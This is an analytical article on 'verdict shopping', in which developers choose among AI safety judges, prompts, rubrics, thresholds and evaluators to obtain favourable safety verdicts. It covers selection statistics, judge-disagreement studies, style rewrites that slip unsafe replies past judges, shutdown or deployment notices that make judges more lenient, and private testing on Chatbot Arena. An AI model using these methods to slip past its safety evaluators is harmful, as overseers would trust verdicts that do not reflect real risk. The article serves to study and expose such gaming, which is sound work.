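# Verdict shopping among AI evaluators and automated compliance judges

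## What verdict shopping is and how much it can gain

Verdict shopping means seeking verdicts on an AI system from several evaluators, or from several settings of one evaluator, and using the favourable one without disclosing the rest. A verdict is a decision on whether a single output or a whole system meets a standard, such as whether a reply is safe or a hiring tool complies with the law. Verdict shopping resembles an older practice in financial auditing called opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion than its current one would.

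AI developers get many of their verdicts from other AI models, which are cheap to run and easy to reconfigure, and others from evaluation vendors, which are outside organisations they hire to test or audit a system. In both cases the developer often picks its own assessor. How much room this leaves for shopping is a separate question from whether anyone does it, since a developer can have the opportunity and never use it.

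### How a language model grades safety

A judge here is an AI model together with its prompt and settings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, a 2026 paper on how language models handle vague criteria, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model assesses outputs against a rubric (the written criteria and scoring scale) as a low-cost stand-in for human graders. One of its examples is OpenAI's test for political bias in ChatGPT, which uses a rubric to instruct a judge model to flag such things as personal political expression, lopsided coverage or dismissal of the user's viewpoint, and then to assign a bias score.

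In safety grading, likewise, the developer runs the system on a set of test prompts and gives each exchange to the judge along with the rubric. Some judges look only at the user's request. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the judge assigns each request a harm category and a severity level, and a written policy determines which combinations count as unsafe. Other judges answer a set of questions about the response. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had their judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether the model refused, whether the response was safe and whether it carried warnings, with a one-line explanation for each answer.

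A program then adds up the answers. If the judge marks 80 of 1,000 replies unsafe, the measured unsafe rate is 8%, and whether the system passes depends on the limit. Few people will ever read the 1,000 individual verdicts behind that result. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, note that human evaluation at this scale would be infeasible, so organisations rely on such judges both in testing and as live filters.

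A judge can pass an unsafe item, which is a false negative, or fail a safe one, which is a false positive. Leniency is a judge's tendency to pass items that another judge would fail, whether or not those passes are correct. A lenient judge may be the better one if the strict judge is failing safe items, which is a large part of why verdict shopping can be hard to tell from good practice.

### What a developer can vary

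- The judge model and its version. A model's name alone may not settle the version. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran under undated identifiers, and a provider can put a newer model behind such a name.
- The prompt, including the wording of the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, argue that a trustworthy judge should return the same verdict when someone rewrites the policy without changing its meaning. A judge without that property offers a new verdict for every paraphrase.
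- The rubric. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gave five judges a standard rubric that asked for the better response, a strict one under which any material error was grounds for rejection, and a third that told the judge to check factual support first. A developer can also have the judge take one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.
- The threshold. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a judge gives each case two threat scores from 1 to 3 and adds them. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or more means unsafe. A developer who counts borderline cases as passes will report a lower unsafe rate than one who counts them as failures, from identical scores.
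- The number of runs. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one judge can give two verdicts on the same reply. The developer can report a single run, a majority of five, or the luckiest.
- The test set: which prompts, how many, in which languages.
- The vendor.

These choices combine to give many possible judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort to get 60 different judges for one yes-or-no question, whether an answer was correct. The choice of model mattered most. A script could run all 60 judges in an afternoon.

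A developer could not try sixty vendors, because each engagement takes money and time. But developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), so a developer can decline to work with a vendor known to be strict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, recommends standard terms of engagement that keep companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, includes the criteria for choosing auditors and whether independent third parties took part in the choice.

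### Retesting, fooling a judge, and second opinions

A developer who retrains a failed system and tests it again is not verdict shopping, because the system has changed and, if the retraining worked, its true unsafe rate has fallen. But a developer who changes almost nothing between ten submissions is in effect testing the same system ten times, and the arithmetic below applies to those tests as much as to ten judges. Running a fresh test set once with the same judge after the last change would distinguish real improvement from repeated tries.

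Verdict shopping also differs from fooling a judge, which means altering outputs so that harmful content gets past a given judge. Eiras and colleagues showed that this can work on every harmful output in a test set. A shopper leaves the outputs unchanged and switches judges. More robust judges help against manipulation but don't prevent shopping, because a shopper can still choose among their verdicts when they disagree.

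Verdict shopping is hard to distinguish from seeking a legitimate second opinion, because judges err and a developer who thinks a failing verdict is wrong may be right. There are also good reasons to consult several judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which a panel of smaller, varied judges tracked human judgment better than a single judge did. Switching to one better judge isn't suspect in itself either. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that the best single model matched or beat a nine-model panel on every dataset he tried.

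These uses differ from shopping in when the developer settles the rule and what happens to the other verdicts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) advise using a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose a method for combining judges, before applying it to new data. A developer who does this has picked a judge for its accuracy, without knowing how it will rate the system being evaluated. A developer who honestly seeks a second opinion also keeps the first on the record, with the reason for preferring the second.

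A developer acting in good faith can still bias results toward passing by rechecking every failure with a second judge but never rechecking a pass. Each recheck may be reasonable, but under this policy the system fails only if both judges fail it.

### The arithmetic of selection

Let q be the probability that one attempt produces a pass. The probability that it fails is 1 − q, and if k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one pass is therefore

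1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a system's true unsafe rate is 8% and the rule sets the limit at 5%, so the system should fail. Suppose also that each judge's estimate of the rate follows a normal distribution centred on 8% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A random sample of about 180 test prompts would produce that much noise even with a perfect judge. The limit is 1.5 standard deviations below the centre, so one judge passes the system about 6.7% of the time. The developer with the sincere but one-sided recheck gets a pass 13% of the time. With ten judges, the chance that all of them fail the system is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 0.50, so the shopper gets a pass about half the time.

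Verdict shopping improves the reported number as well as the odds. For normal errors, the most favourable of ten estimates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations from the centre, a value that follows from the tables in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. In this example, the expected lowest of ten estimates is therefore 8 − 2 × 1.54, or about 4.9%. Every judge is right on average, and the shopper gets the lower number without saying anything false, by choosing which estimate to publish.

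### When judges share their errors

Assuming that judges err independently probably overstates the gain from shopping, because judges that learned from similar text, or that grade the same test prompts, will tend to be wrong together. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. Half the variance of each judge's error then comes from a part that all ten share, and half from a part unique to that judge. Shopping exploits only the unique part, whose standard deviation is 2 × √0.5, or 1.41. The expected lowest of ten estimates becomes 8 − 1.41 × 1.54, or about 5.8%.

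In general, a common correlation ρ shrinks the gain from selection by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence*, proved this for normal estimates of equal true values, with gene-expression studies in mind. The chance of a pass has to be calculated separately, and for ten judges it falls from 50% to about 30%. The lowest estimate averages 5.8% but still falls below 5% fairly often.

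| Judges tried | Chance of a pass, independent errors | Chance of a pass, correlation 0.5 | Expected lowest estimate, independent errors | Expected lowest estimate, correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 11.5% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 21.2% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 74.9% | 40.8% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

A correlation of 0.5 is within the range that studies have measured. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges built from five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Among three leading models from three different companies, the average was 0.56. Kohli found an average of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, and he estimates that together they carry about as much information as two independent votes.

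These figures should not be used directly in the table, though, because they measure whether judges err on the same items after adjusting for each judge's overall error rate. Two judges can find the same cases hard while one passes far more cases than the other, and a shopper can benefit from that difference in pass rates alone. The correlation of 0.5 is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate for real safety judges.

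The test set also affects how correlated the scores are. Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight configurations of one small language model on a question-answering benchmark and measured how far the best score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy. The overstatement averaged 3.1 percentage points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points when each answered its own 8 questions. Part of that gap arises because 8 questions give a noisier score than 64. The rest arises because an easy batch of shared questions lifts all eight scores together and gives none of them an edge. So a developer who is allowed to draw a fresh test set for every attempt stands to gain more than one who must keep the test set fixed.

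The closest measured example of a search over judge-like settings comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. When the human labels showed no significant difference, a model's labels wrongly showed one 26% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the model. Someone who could choose the model and prompt after seeing the results could produce a false difference for 94.4% of these hypotheses, or 69.7% if limited to the seven best models.

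That last number is far lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Seven models with at least five prompts each make 35 or more attempts, each with an error rate of roughly 27%. If they were independent, at least one would go wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The actual success rate is about what four independent attempts would give. Some hypotheses come out right under nearly every configuration and others come out wrong under most, so later attempts add very little. Even so, trying all the configurations raised the risk of a wrong result from about one in four to better than two in three. Baumann and colleagues calculated what a cheat could achieve, but did not look for researchers who had cheated. They also studied statistical significance rather than unsafe rates, so the percentages will not carry over to safety verdicts, but I expect the pattern will.

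### What disclosing the number of attempts does

A reader who knows k can correct for much of this gain. Suppose a developer reports an unsafe rate of 4.9% and says it is the lowest of ten independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reader adds back the expected gain of 3.1 points and gets 8%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reader adds back 2.2 points and gets about 7.1%, which is still over the limit.

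Without knowing k, a reader can't tell whether the same 4.9% is a single estimate for a system that really is at 4.9%, the best of five for a system at 7.2%, or the best of fifty for one at 9.4%. Reading the evaluation report more carefully will not help.

A bare pass loses its value in the same way. The 8% system can be compared with a safe one whose true rate is 3%. A single judge passes the safe system 84% of the time and the unsafe one 7% of the time, so the safe system is about 12.6 times as likely to pass. If only the best of ten verdicts is reported, the safe system passes practically always and the unsafe one half the time, which makes the safe system only twice as likely to pass. A reader who does not know about the other nine attempts will overestimate how strongly the pass indicates safety.

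Investment research has faced this problem for longer. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) discuss trading strategies that look good on past data because someone tried many of them. They warn that ignoring the number of trials leads to over-optimistic expectations, and they adjust the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, to account for that number.

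To make the correction, the reader needs to know not only k but also roughly how noisy each estimate is and how strongly the errors are correlated. Viakhirev and colleagues give an upper bound for cases where the correlation is unknown. With ten estimates as noisy as those in the example, and no negative correlation between any two, selection cannot lower the reported rate by more than 5.7 points on average, whatever the distribution of the errors. This bound is loose but requires no further tests. Publishing all ten estimates would be better, because the reader could then average them. With independent errors, the average would pass the 8% system about once in a million evaluations. With a correlation of 0.5, it would do so about 2% of the time, still well below the 7% for a single judge.

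A count of attempts can also mislead when some judges are consistently more lenient than others. A developer can find a lenient judge this year, use only that judge next year, and truthfully report a single attempt. If the estimates differed only by luck, the developer would have to search again for every new system. When the differences last, k is meaningful only if it includes the attempts that went into choosing the judge.

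## How safety verdicts change with the judge model, prompt and rubric

Some of the difference between two judges' verdicts is random, and some persists from one evaluation to the next. Researchers measure the persistent part by having several judges grade the same fixed set of outputs and comparing the verdicts. Several groups have done this for safety since 2025, mostly because they needed to pick a judge or doubted published results on how easily attackers can defeat a model's safeguards. None set out to study verdict shopping, but their results show how much someone could change a verdict by choosing the judge.

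### Two judges on the same 190 turns

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a platform for testing whether AI models can be talked into helping with harmful requests. For its judge, they tried two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, on 190 conversation turns from attacks on six models. Both judges had the same prompt and ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The judges sorted each reply into one of five categories, from full compliance with the harmful request to direct refusal or no usable answer.

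GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 chose the same category for 83.7% of the turns. GPT-4o found full compliance in 23 turns (12.1% of the total) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (4.7%). In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 chose a milder category. If the judges were equally strict and differed only by chance, all 14 would go the same way about once in 8,000 tries. On these turns, a developer held to a 10% limit on full compliance would fail with GPT-4o and pass with GPT-5.2, so trying both judges would be enough to get a pass.

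The rule for what counts as a failure can matter even more than the judge. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, Wang and colleagues calculated each attack's success rate twice, first counting only full compliance and then adding partial compliance, meaning incomplete help that someone could still act on. Against Gemini 3 Flash, an attack that escalates gradually from harmless questions succeeded 27% of the time on the first count and 83% on the second. Across the six target models, the gap for that attack ranged from 34 to 56 percentage points. For harmful requests made directly in text, the two counts averaged 3.1% and 4.4%, because the models nearly always refused. An evaluator therefore has much more room to choose a convenient rule when the test produces many borderline replies.

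### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement rates make judges look more consistent than they are when most verdicts are the same. Two judges that each passed 90% of replies at random would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters, corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of items on which the judges agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Then

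κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed on whether a reply was full compliance in 176 of 190 turns, so p_o is 0.926. Chance alone would give 0.843, since both judges answer "no" for most turns. Kappa is therefore 0.083/0.157, or about 0.53. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of judges.

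Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in the results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who had six judges grade the same replies. On 300 English replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made automated decisions about people, the judges' raw agreement on safety was 74%. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, so they agreed no more than expected by chance. On 56 replies to requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics, alpha was 0.60.

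One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice unsafe because it applied a rule that language models should not give advice in those fields at all. The other judges mostly did not. Because the judges differed on the standard, a more capable judge would not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Stating the rule in the rubric might, but then the developer of a financial-advice tool could influence the result by choosing whether to include it.

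Kappa is only a rough guide to how much a shopper can gain. It can be low when one verdict is rare, even if the judges seldom differ. It also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, so two judges can disagree about many replies and still produce the same unsafe rate. A developer who picks one judge for the whole test gains only if the rates differ, but one who picks a judge for each reply, for instance by sending only the failures to a second judge, can gain even when the rates are the same.

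### Seven judges at PwC

The largest of these comparisons comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. For *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) needed labelled examples to train small, cheap safety classifiers. They collected 563,216 pairs of prompts and replies from 16 models, mostly from adversarial tests, and had seven judges mark each reply harmful or safe. Two of the judges were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained for safety labelling. The other five were general-purpose language models given instructions, mostly taken from published safety benchmarks.

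The seven judges agreed little overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232. Between pairs of judges, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.033 to 0.668. The highest figure was for the SorryBench and AILuminate judges, which ran on models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The lowest was for two judges that both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had different instructions, and their verdicts were almost unrelated. One of them, which the paper calls the Claude Judge, labelled replies as harmful or safe. The other, StrongReject, scored each reply against a rubric on a continuous scale.

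That pair comes close to testing the rubric alone, but the prompt wording, criteria and scoring scale all changed together, and someone also had to choose the cut-off that turns a StrongReject score into a yes or a no. A clean test would keep the model and the output format fixed and change one criterion at a time.

This result is compatible with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, because their prompts all asked the same question, while the two PwC judges were in effect answering different ones. I suspect a developer who can rewrite the question has more room to shop for a verdict than one who can only change the model.

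To get reliable training labels, Jeon and colleagues kept only the replies that every responding judge called safe or that at least five of the seven called harmful, which removed 45.4% of the data. Where all seven judges had answered, at least one had called each discarded reply harmful and at least three had called it safe. So for nearly half of this collection, a developer could have got either verdict on a reply by choosing among seven ordinary judges. Agreement between judges was lowest, with a kappa of 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Everyday conversations would presumably produce far less disagreement.

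The same judges also graded a separate set of 42,899 replies from four leading models to prompts that were not in the training data.

| Judge | Underlying model | Share of replies marked harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench judge | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | its own | 3.5% |
| AILuminate judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge | GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | its own | 9.1% |
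| Claude Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% |
| StrongReject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% |

Under a 5% limit like the one in the earlier example, two of these judges would pass the four models as a group and five would fail them. The strictest judges marked eight times as many replies harmful as the most lenient judge did, and with this many replies, chance explains very little of that gap.

Claude Judge and StrongReject happened to mark the same share of responses as harmful on this smaller set, although their kappa on the larger collection was near zero. So a developer who needed only a favourable total would have gained nothing by switching between them.

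The table does not show which judge is right. Jeon and colleagues compared the judges with reference labels, but those labels came from the benchmarks and described the prompts, not the replies. A reply that refuses a dangerous request would get the same label as one that fulfils it. The two strictest judges may have been failing thousands of safe replies.

### Comparing judges with human readers

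To find out which judge is right, people have to read the replies. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels. They used five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. People rated replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

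Schwinn and colleagues then ran four published safety judges on a subset of 2,746 replies. Human readers had judged half of these harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's replies to unmodified harmful requests, and up to 58% of the time on another's. Moving the pass mark did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking one model's harmful replies above its harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

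These results apply to a hard subset of replies. To save labelling effort, the researchers showed people only replies that another automated judge had already marked harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which all four judges would probably have got right. The same judges would look much better on an ordinary mix of replies, so "coin flip" describes their performance on contested cases. Those are also the cases where the choice of judge changes the result.

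Many of the errors were false alarms. By the paper's counts, human readers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that harmless ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) So a developer who disputes a failing verdict and asks for another judge will often have a good case.

Researchers who publish attacks have the opposite incentive to developers, because a judge that finds more harm makes an attack look stronger. One of the five attacks studied by Schwinn and colleagues makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the results, which creates many chances for a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers used the human labels to adjust for false alarms.

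Human readers in the MUSE study also disagreed with the judge. They checked 140 replies and accepted only 58% of GPT-5.2's findings of full compliance, although GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the replies they put in that category themselves. GPT-5.2 therefore found too much full compliance, even though it found less than the other judge. The readers also disagreed with each other. On 50 replies that two people labelled, their kappa for full compliance was 0.56, about the same as the 0.53 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on a different sample. If careful readers disagree this much about what counts as full compliance, better judges alone are unlikely to remove the disagreement.

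### Sensitivity to style

A judge can also change its verdict when the substance of a reply stays the same. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them unsafe, in three ordinary styles. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies almost the same labels as the originals. Four safety judges then graded them. In one style, the HarmBench judge's false-negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, meaning that it passed 12 more of the 50 unsafe replies. Llama Guard 3's rate in the same style fell from 0.04 to 0.02. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 unsafe replies, but such a large difference between the two judges is unlikely to be noise.

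Vishnubhotla and colleagues found similar instability with paraphrases and translations. They generated ten rewrites of each advice reply and measured how often a judge gave all versions the same safety verdict. Raw agreement was 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and above 97% for four of the other five judges, though some of those judges were consistent mainly because they almost always gave the same answer. Gemini marked one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

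Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, from five model families. The judges compared two replies at a time and decided which was safer, rather than passing or failing each one. In one test, the two replies were identical except for some apologetic phrasing, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, Command R clearly favored the other version, and Command R Plus was close to neutral. When the judges compared replies from two different models, which is closer to normal use, adding apologetic phrasing to one model's replies changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

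A developer can get a more favourable verdict by changing the judge, without altering its system's outputs. Every model has a typical way of writing, and some judges will happen to score that style higher. A developer who tries several judges and keeps the most favourable one may unknowingly be choosing it for that reason.

Rerunning the same judge gives a developer less chance of getting a different verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their evaluations at temperature 0, a setting that many users assume produces identical answers. Most judges changed almost none of their votes, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of them. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the computation. Votes that change in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total, so rerunning a judge at this setting would mainly help a developer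 who is very close to the limit.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

The developer also writes the text around the rubric. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether verdicts change when that text mentions consequences. Three open-weight judges graded the same 1,520 responses, which included clearly fine answers, subtly harmful ones, refusals and overtly harmful ones. Each judge graded every response four times, once with no added context and once with each of three short notices, giving 18,240 judgments. The notices said that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be shut down permanently, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

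Judges became more lenient on average under all three notices. The largest shift on the paper's two safety benchmarks came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 grading subtly harmful replies to HarmBench prompts. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with the notice about deployment to millions of users, a fall of 9.8 percentage points. The researchers had expected that notice to make judges stricter. The threat of permanent shutdown lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points. So it's not clear that the judges were responding to the stated consequences. The experiment did not test an irrelevant notice of similar length, which would have shown how much any added text changes the verdicts. The DeepSeek-R1 judge also ran with some randomness, so part of its shift, measured on 150 replies, could be ordinary variation between runs.

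The typical effect is much smaller than 9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice. The detailed results in their appendix average 0.3 to 2.6 points for the same benchmarks. All nine averages still show a shift towards leniency, but some individual results show no change or a stricter judge. The effect is probably real for these judges, though small and uneven. Gupta and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

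The DeepSeek-R1 judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these explanations found no mention of the consequences. This is surprising because the search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "permanently", which could easily come up in a discussion of harmful content, so the search may have missed something. If the finding holds, reading a judge's explanations would not reveal that a notice had influenced it, though publishing the full prompt would at least reveal the notice.

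### Newer judges and juries

Many of the judges in these experiments are old or small, and stronger ones may agree more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models were much more correlated than those of judges built from smaller open models, which would give a shopper fewer disagreements to exploit. None of the experiments in this section used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, and those could disagree considerably less.

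But agreement also depends on what the judges are grading. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a small open-weight safety classifier. On 1,175 replies to direct requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time on whether the reply fully complied, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 turns from multi-turn attacks, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. Much of that gap came from partial compliance, which WildGuard tends to count as harmful. Better judges would not settle whether partial compliance should count as harmful. A developer can also keep using an older, lenient judge after better ones appear, unless someone questions the choice.

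A second remedy is to use a jury, a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries. The first used the larger models from each family, the second used the smaller models, and the third used three judges chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. The third jury did best. It was far less sensitive to irrelevant features than the typical single judge, though apologetic phrasing and the order of the two replies still affected it. All three juries matched human preferences about as well as the best single judges.

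Schwinn and colleagues had less success averaging the scores of their four judges, as the averages showed no clear relationship with the human ratings. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong.

The two findings are compatible because a vote cancels errors that differ between judges but keeps those they share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked judges whose errors differed, while Schwinn and colleagues tested an existing set on replies, many of which had already fooled another judge. Kohli estimates that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent votes, which also suggests that adding judges to a jury soon stops helping.

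A jury limits shopping only if someone fixes its membership before seeing the results. The seven PwC judges could form 35 three-member juries, and a developer could try them all without rerunning any judge. Rules for missing votes also leave some room for shopping. Jeon and colleagues dropped any judge that failed to return a valid label and took the majority of the rest, so the number of votes needed to call a reply harmful varied between replies.

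### Reporting several judges

Some researchers deal with the problem by publishing results from more than one judge. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks spread over several turns. They used gpt-5-mini as the judge for their main results and also ran five other judges. Across 3,738 conversations, the six judges' verdicts had only a moderate positive correlation. They warn against treating any single judge's attack success rate as the truth, and report that their method outperformed the alternatives under all six.

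A system's lead under six different judges is good evidence for a ranking, since the choice of judge would be hard to use as an explanation. It is less useful for checking a compliance limit, because the judges can agree that system A is safer than system B and still give different unsafe rates for A, some below the limit and some above. Someone would still have to decide in advance which judge counts, or how to combine their results.

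Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published the comparison behind their choice of judge. They chose GPT-5.2, which they described as the more conservative option. It was stricter about what counts as a successful attack, and therefore more lenient towards the models under test. A developer of one of those models would have lowered its own reported rate of harmful compliance by making the same choice. Wang and colleagues had a separate reason to reject GPT-4o, which was both the attacker and one of the targets in their study. The human check also suggests that GPT-5.2 still overcounted compliance. Their choice is not verdict shopping, because they disclosed the results from both judges.

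None of these studies documents a developer that tried several judge models, kept the favourable verdict and hid the rest, but none looked for one, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The studies do establish that developers have the opportunity, which is large for contested replies and small for plain refusals. Published results would rarely reveal that a developer had done this. If Wang and colleagues had left out their appendix on choosing a judge, readers would have seen only GPT-5.2's verdicts and would not have known that GPT-4o found full compliance more than twice as often.

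## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders seldom learn how many evaluations preceded a published score. In early 2025, researchers counted some of them on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers were testing many unreleased versions of their models there, under rules that let them publish only their preferred version's score. This differed from judge shopping because the developers varied the model and kept the same evaluator. But people reading the leaderboard faced the same problem, because they did not know how many attempts the developers had made.

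### How votes become ratings

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it has since become LMArena and then simply Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β such that model i beats model j with probability

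1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Arena finds the strength β for each model that best fits the votes and converts it to a score with the formula 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β. A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning, and one with a 50-point lead wins 57% of the time. Scores near the top are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

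Scores are also noisy. Singh and colleagues estimate that the standard error for evenly matched models is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Counting the private models

Arena tests unreleased models under codenames. To find out who made them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 paired comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. The researchers attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. On Arena's leaderboard for models that read images, they attributed another 16 to Meta, bringing its total to 43.

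A model's replies can misidentify its maker. Several of the private models named OpenAI or Google in their replies, but the researchers attributed them to Arena's own research. The evidence for Meta is stronger. Twenty of the 27 models named Meta or Llama in at least eight replies each, and the other seven, codenamed unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, did so in one to four replies. Arena's published objections to the paper do not dispute the count. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says Arena's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta with testing before the Llama 4 release, as they had helped other developers.

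Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so they could not show that Meta published its highest-scoring variant or how many points it gained by choosing among variants.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered rose to second place, but Meta released a different version for download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was customised to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

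### How much extra attempts gain

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from private testing with a simulation and a live experiment. In the simulation, a developer has a family of variants whose true scores average 1200, tests some of them in simulated votes and keeps the one with the highest score. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at about 100 points, and Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, an objection that also applies to the lower figure.

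In the paper's appendix, Singh and colleagues separately analyze identical variants, whose scores differ only by noise. They estimate the gain from choosing the best of N as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of each score. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, this gives 17.7 points. The formula is an upper bound, and the exact average for normal errors is about 14 points. Arena's own simulation with the same numbers of tests and votes gave about 11 points, so the two sides nearly agree on how much a developer can gain by luck.

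They disagree about variants whose true strengths differ. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues' example value. The highest score will be about 42 points above the family's average. About 38 of those points reflect a better model, and about 4 are luck. If all 27 variants were identical, the gain would be about 13 points, all of it luck. Singh and colleagues count the full gain as bias, but the score overstates the chosen model's true strength only by the part due to luck.

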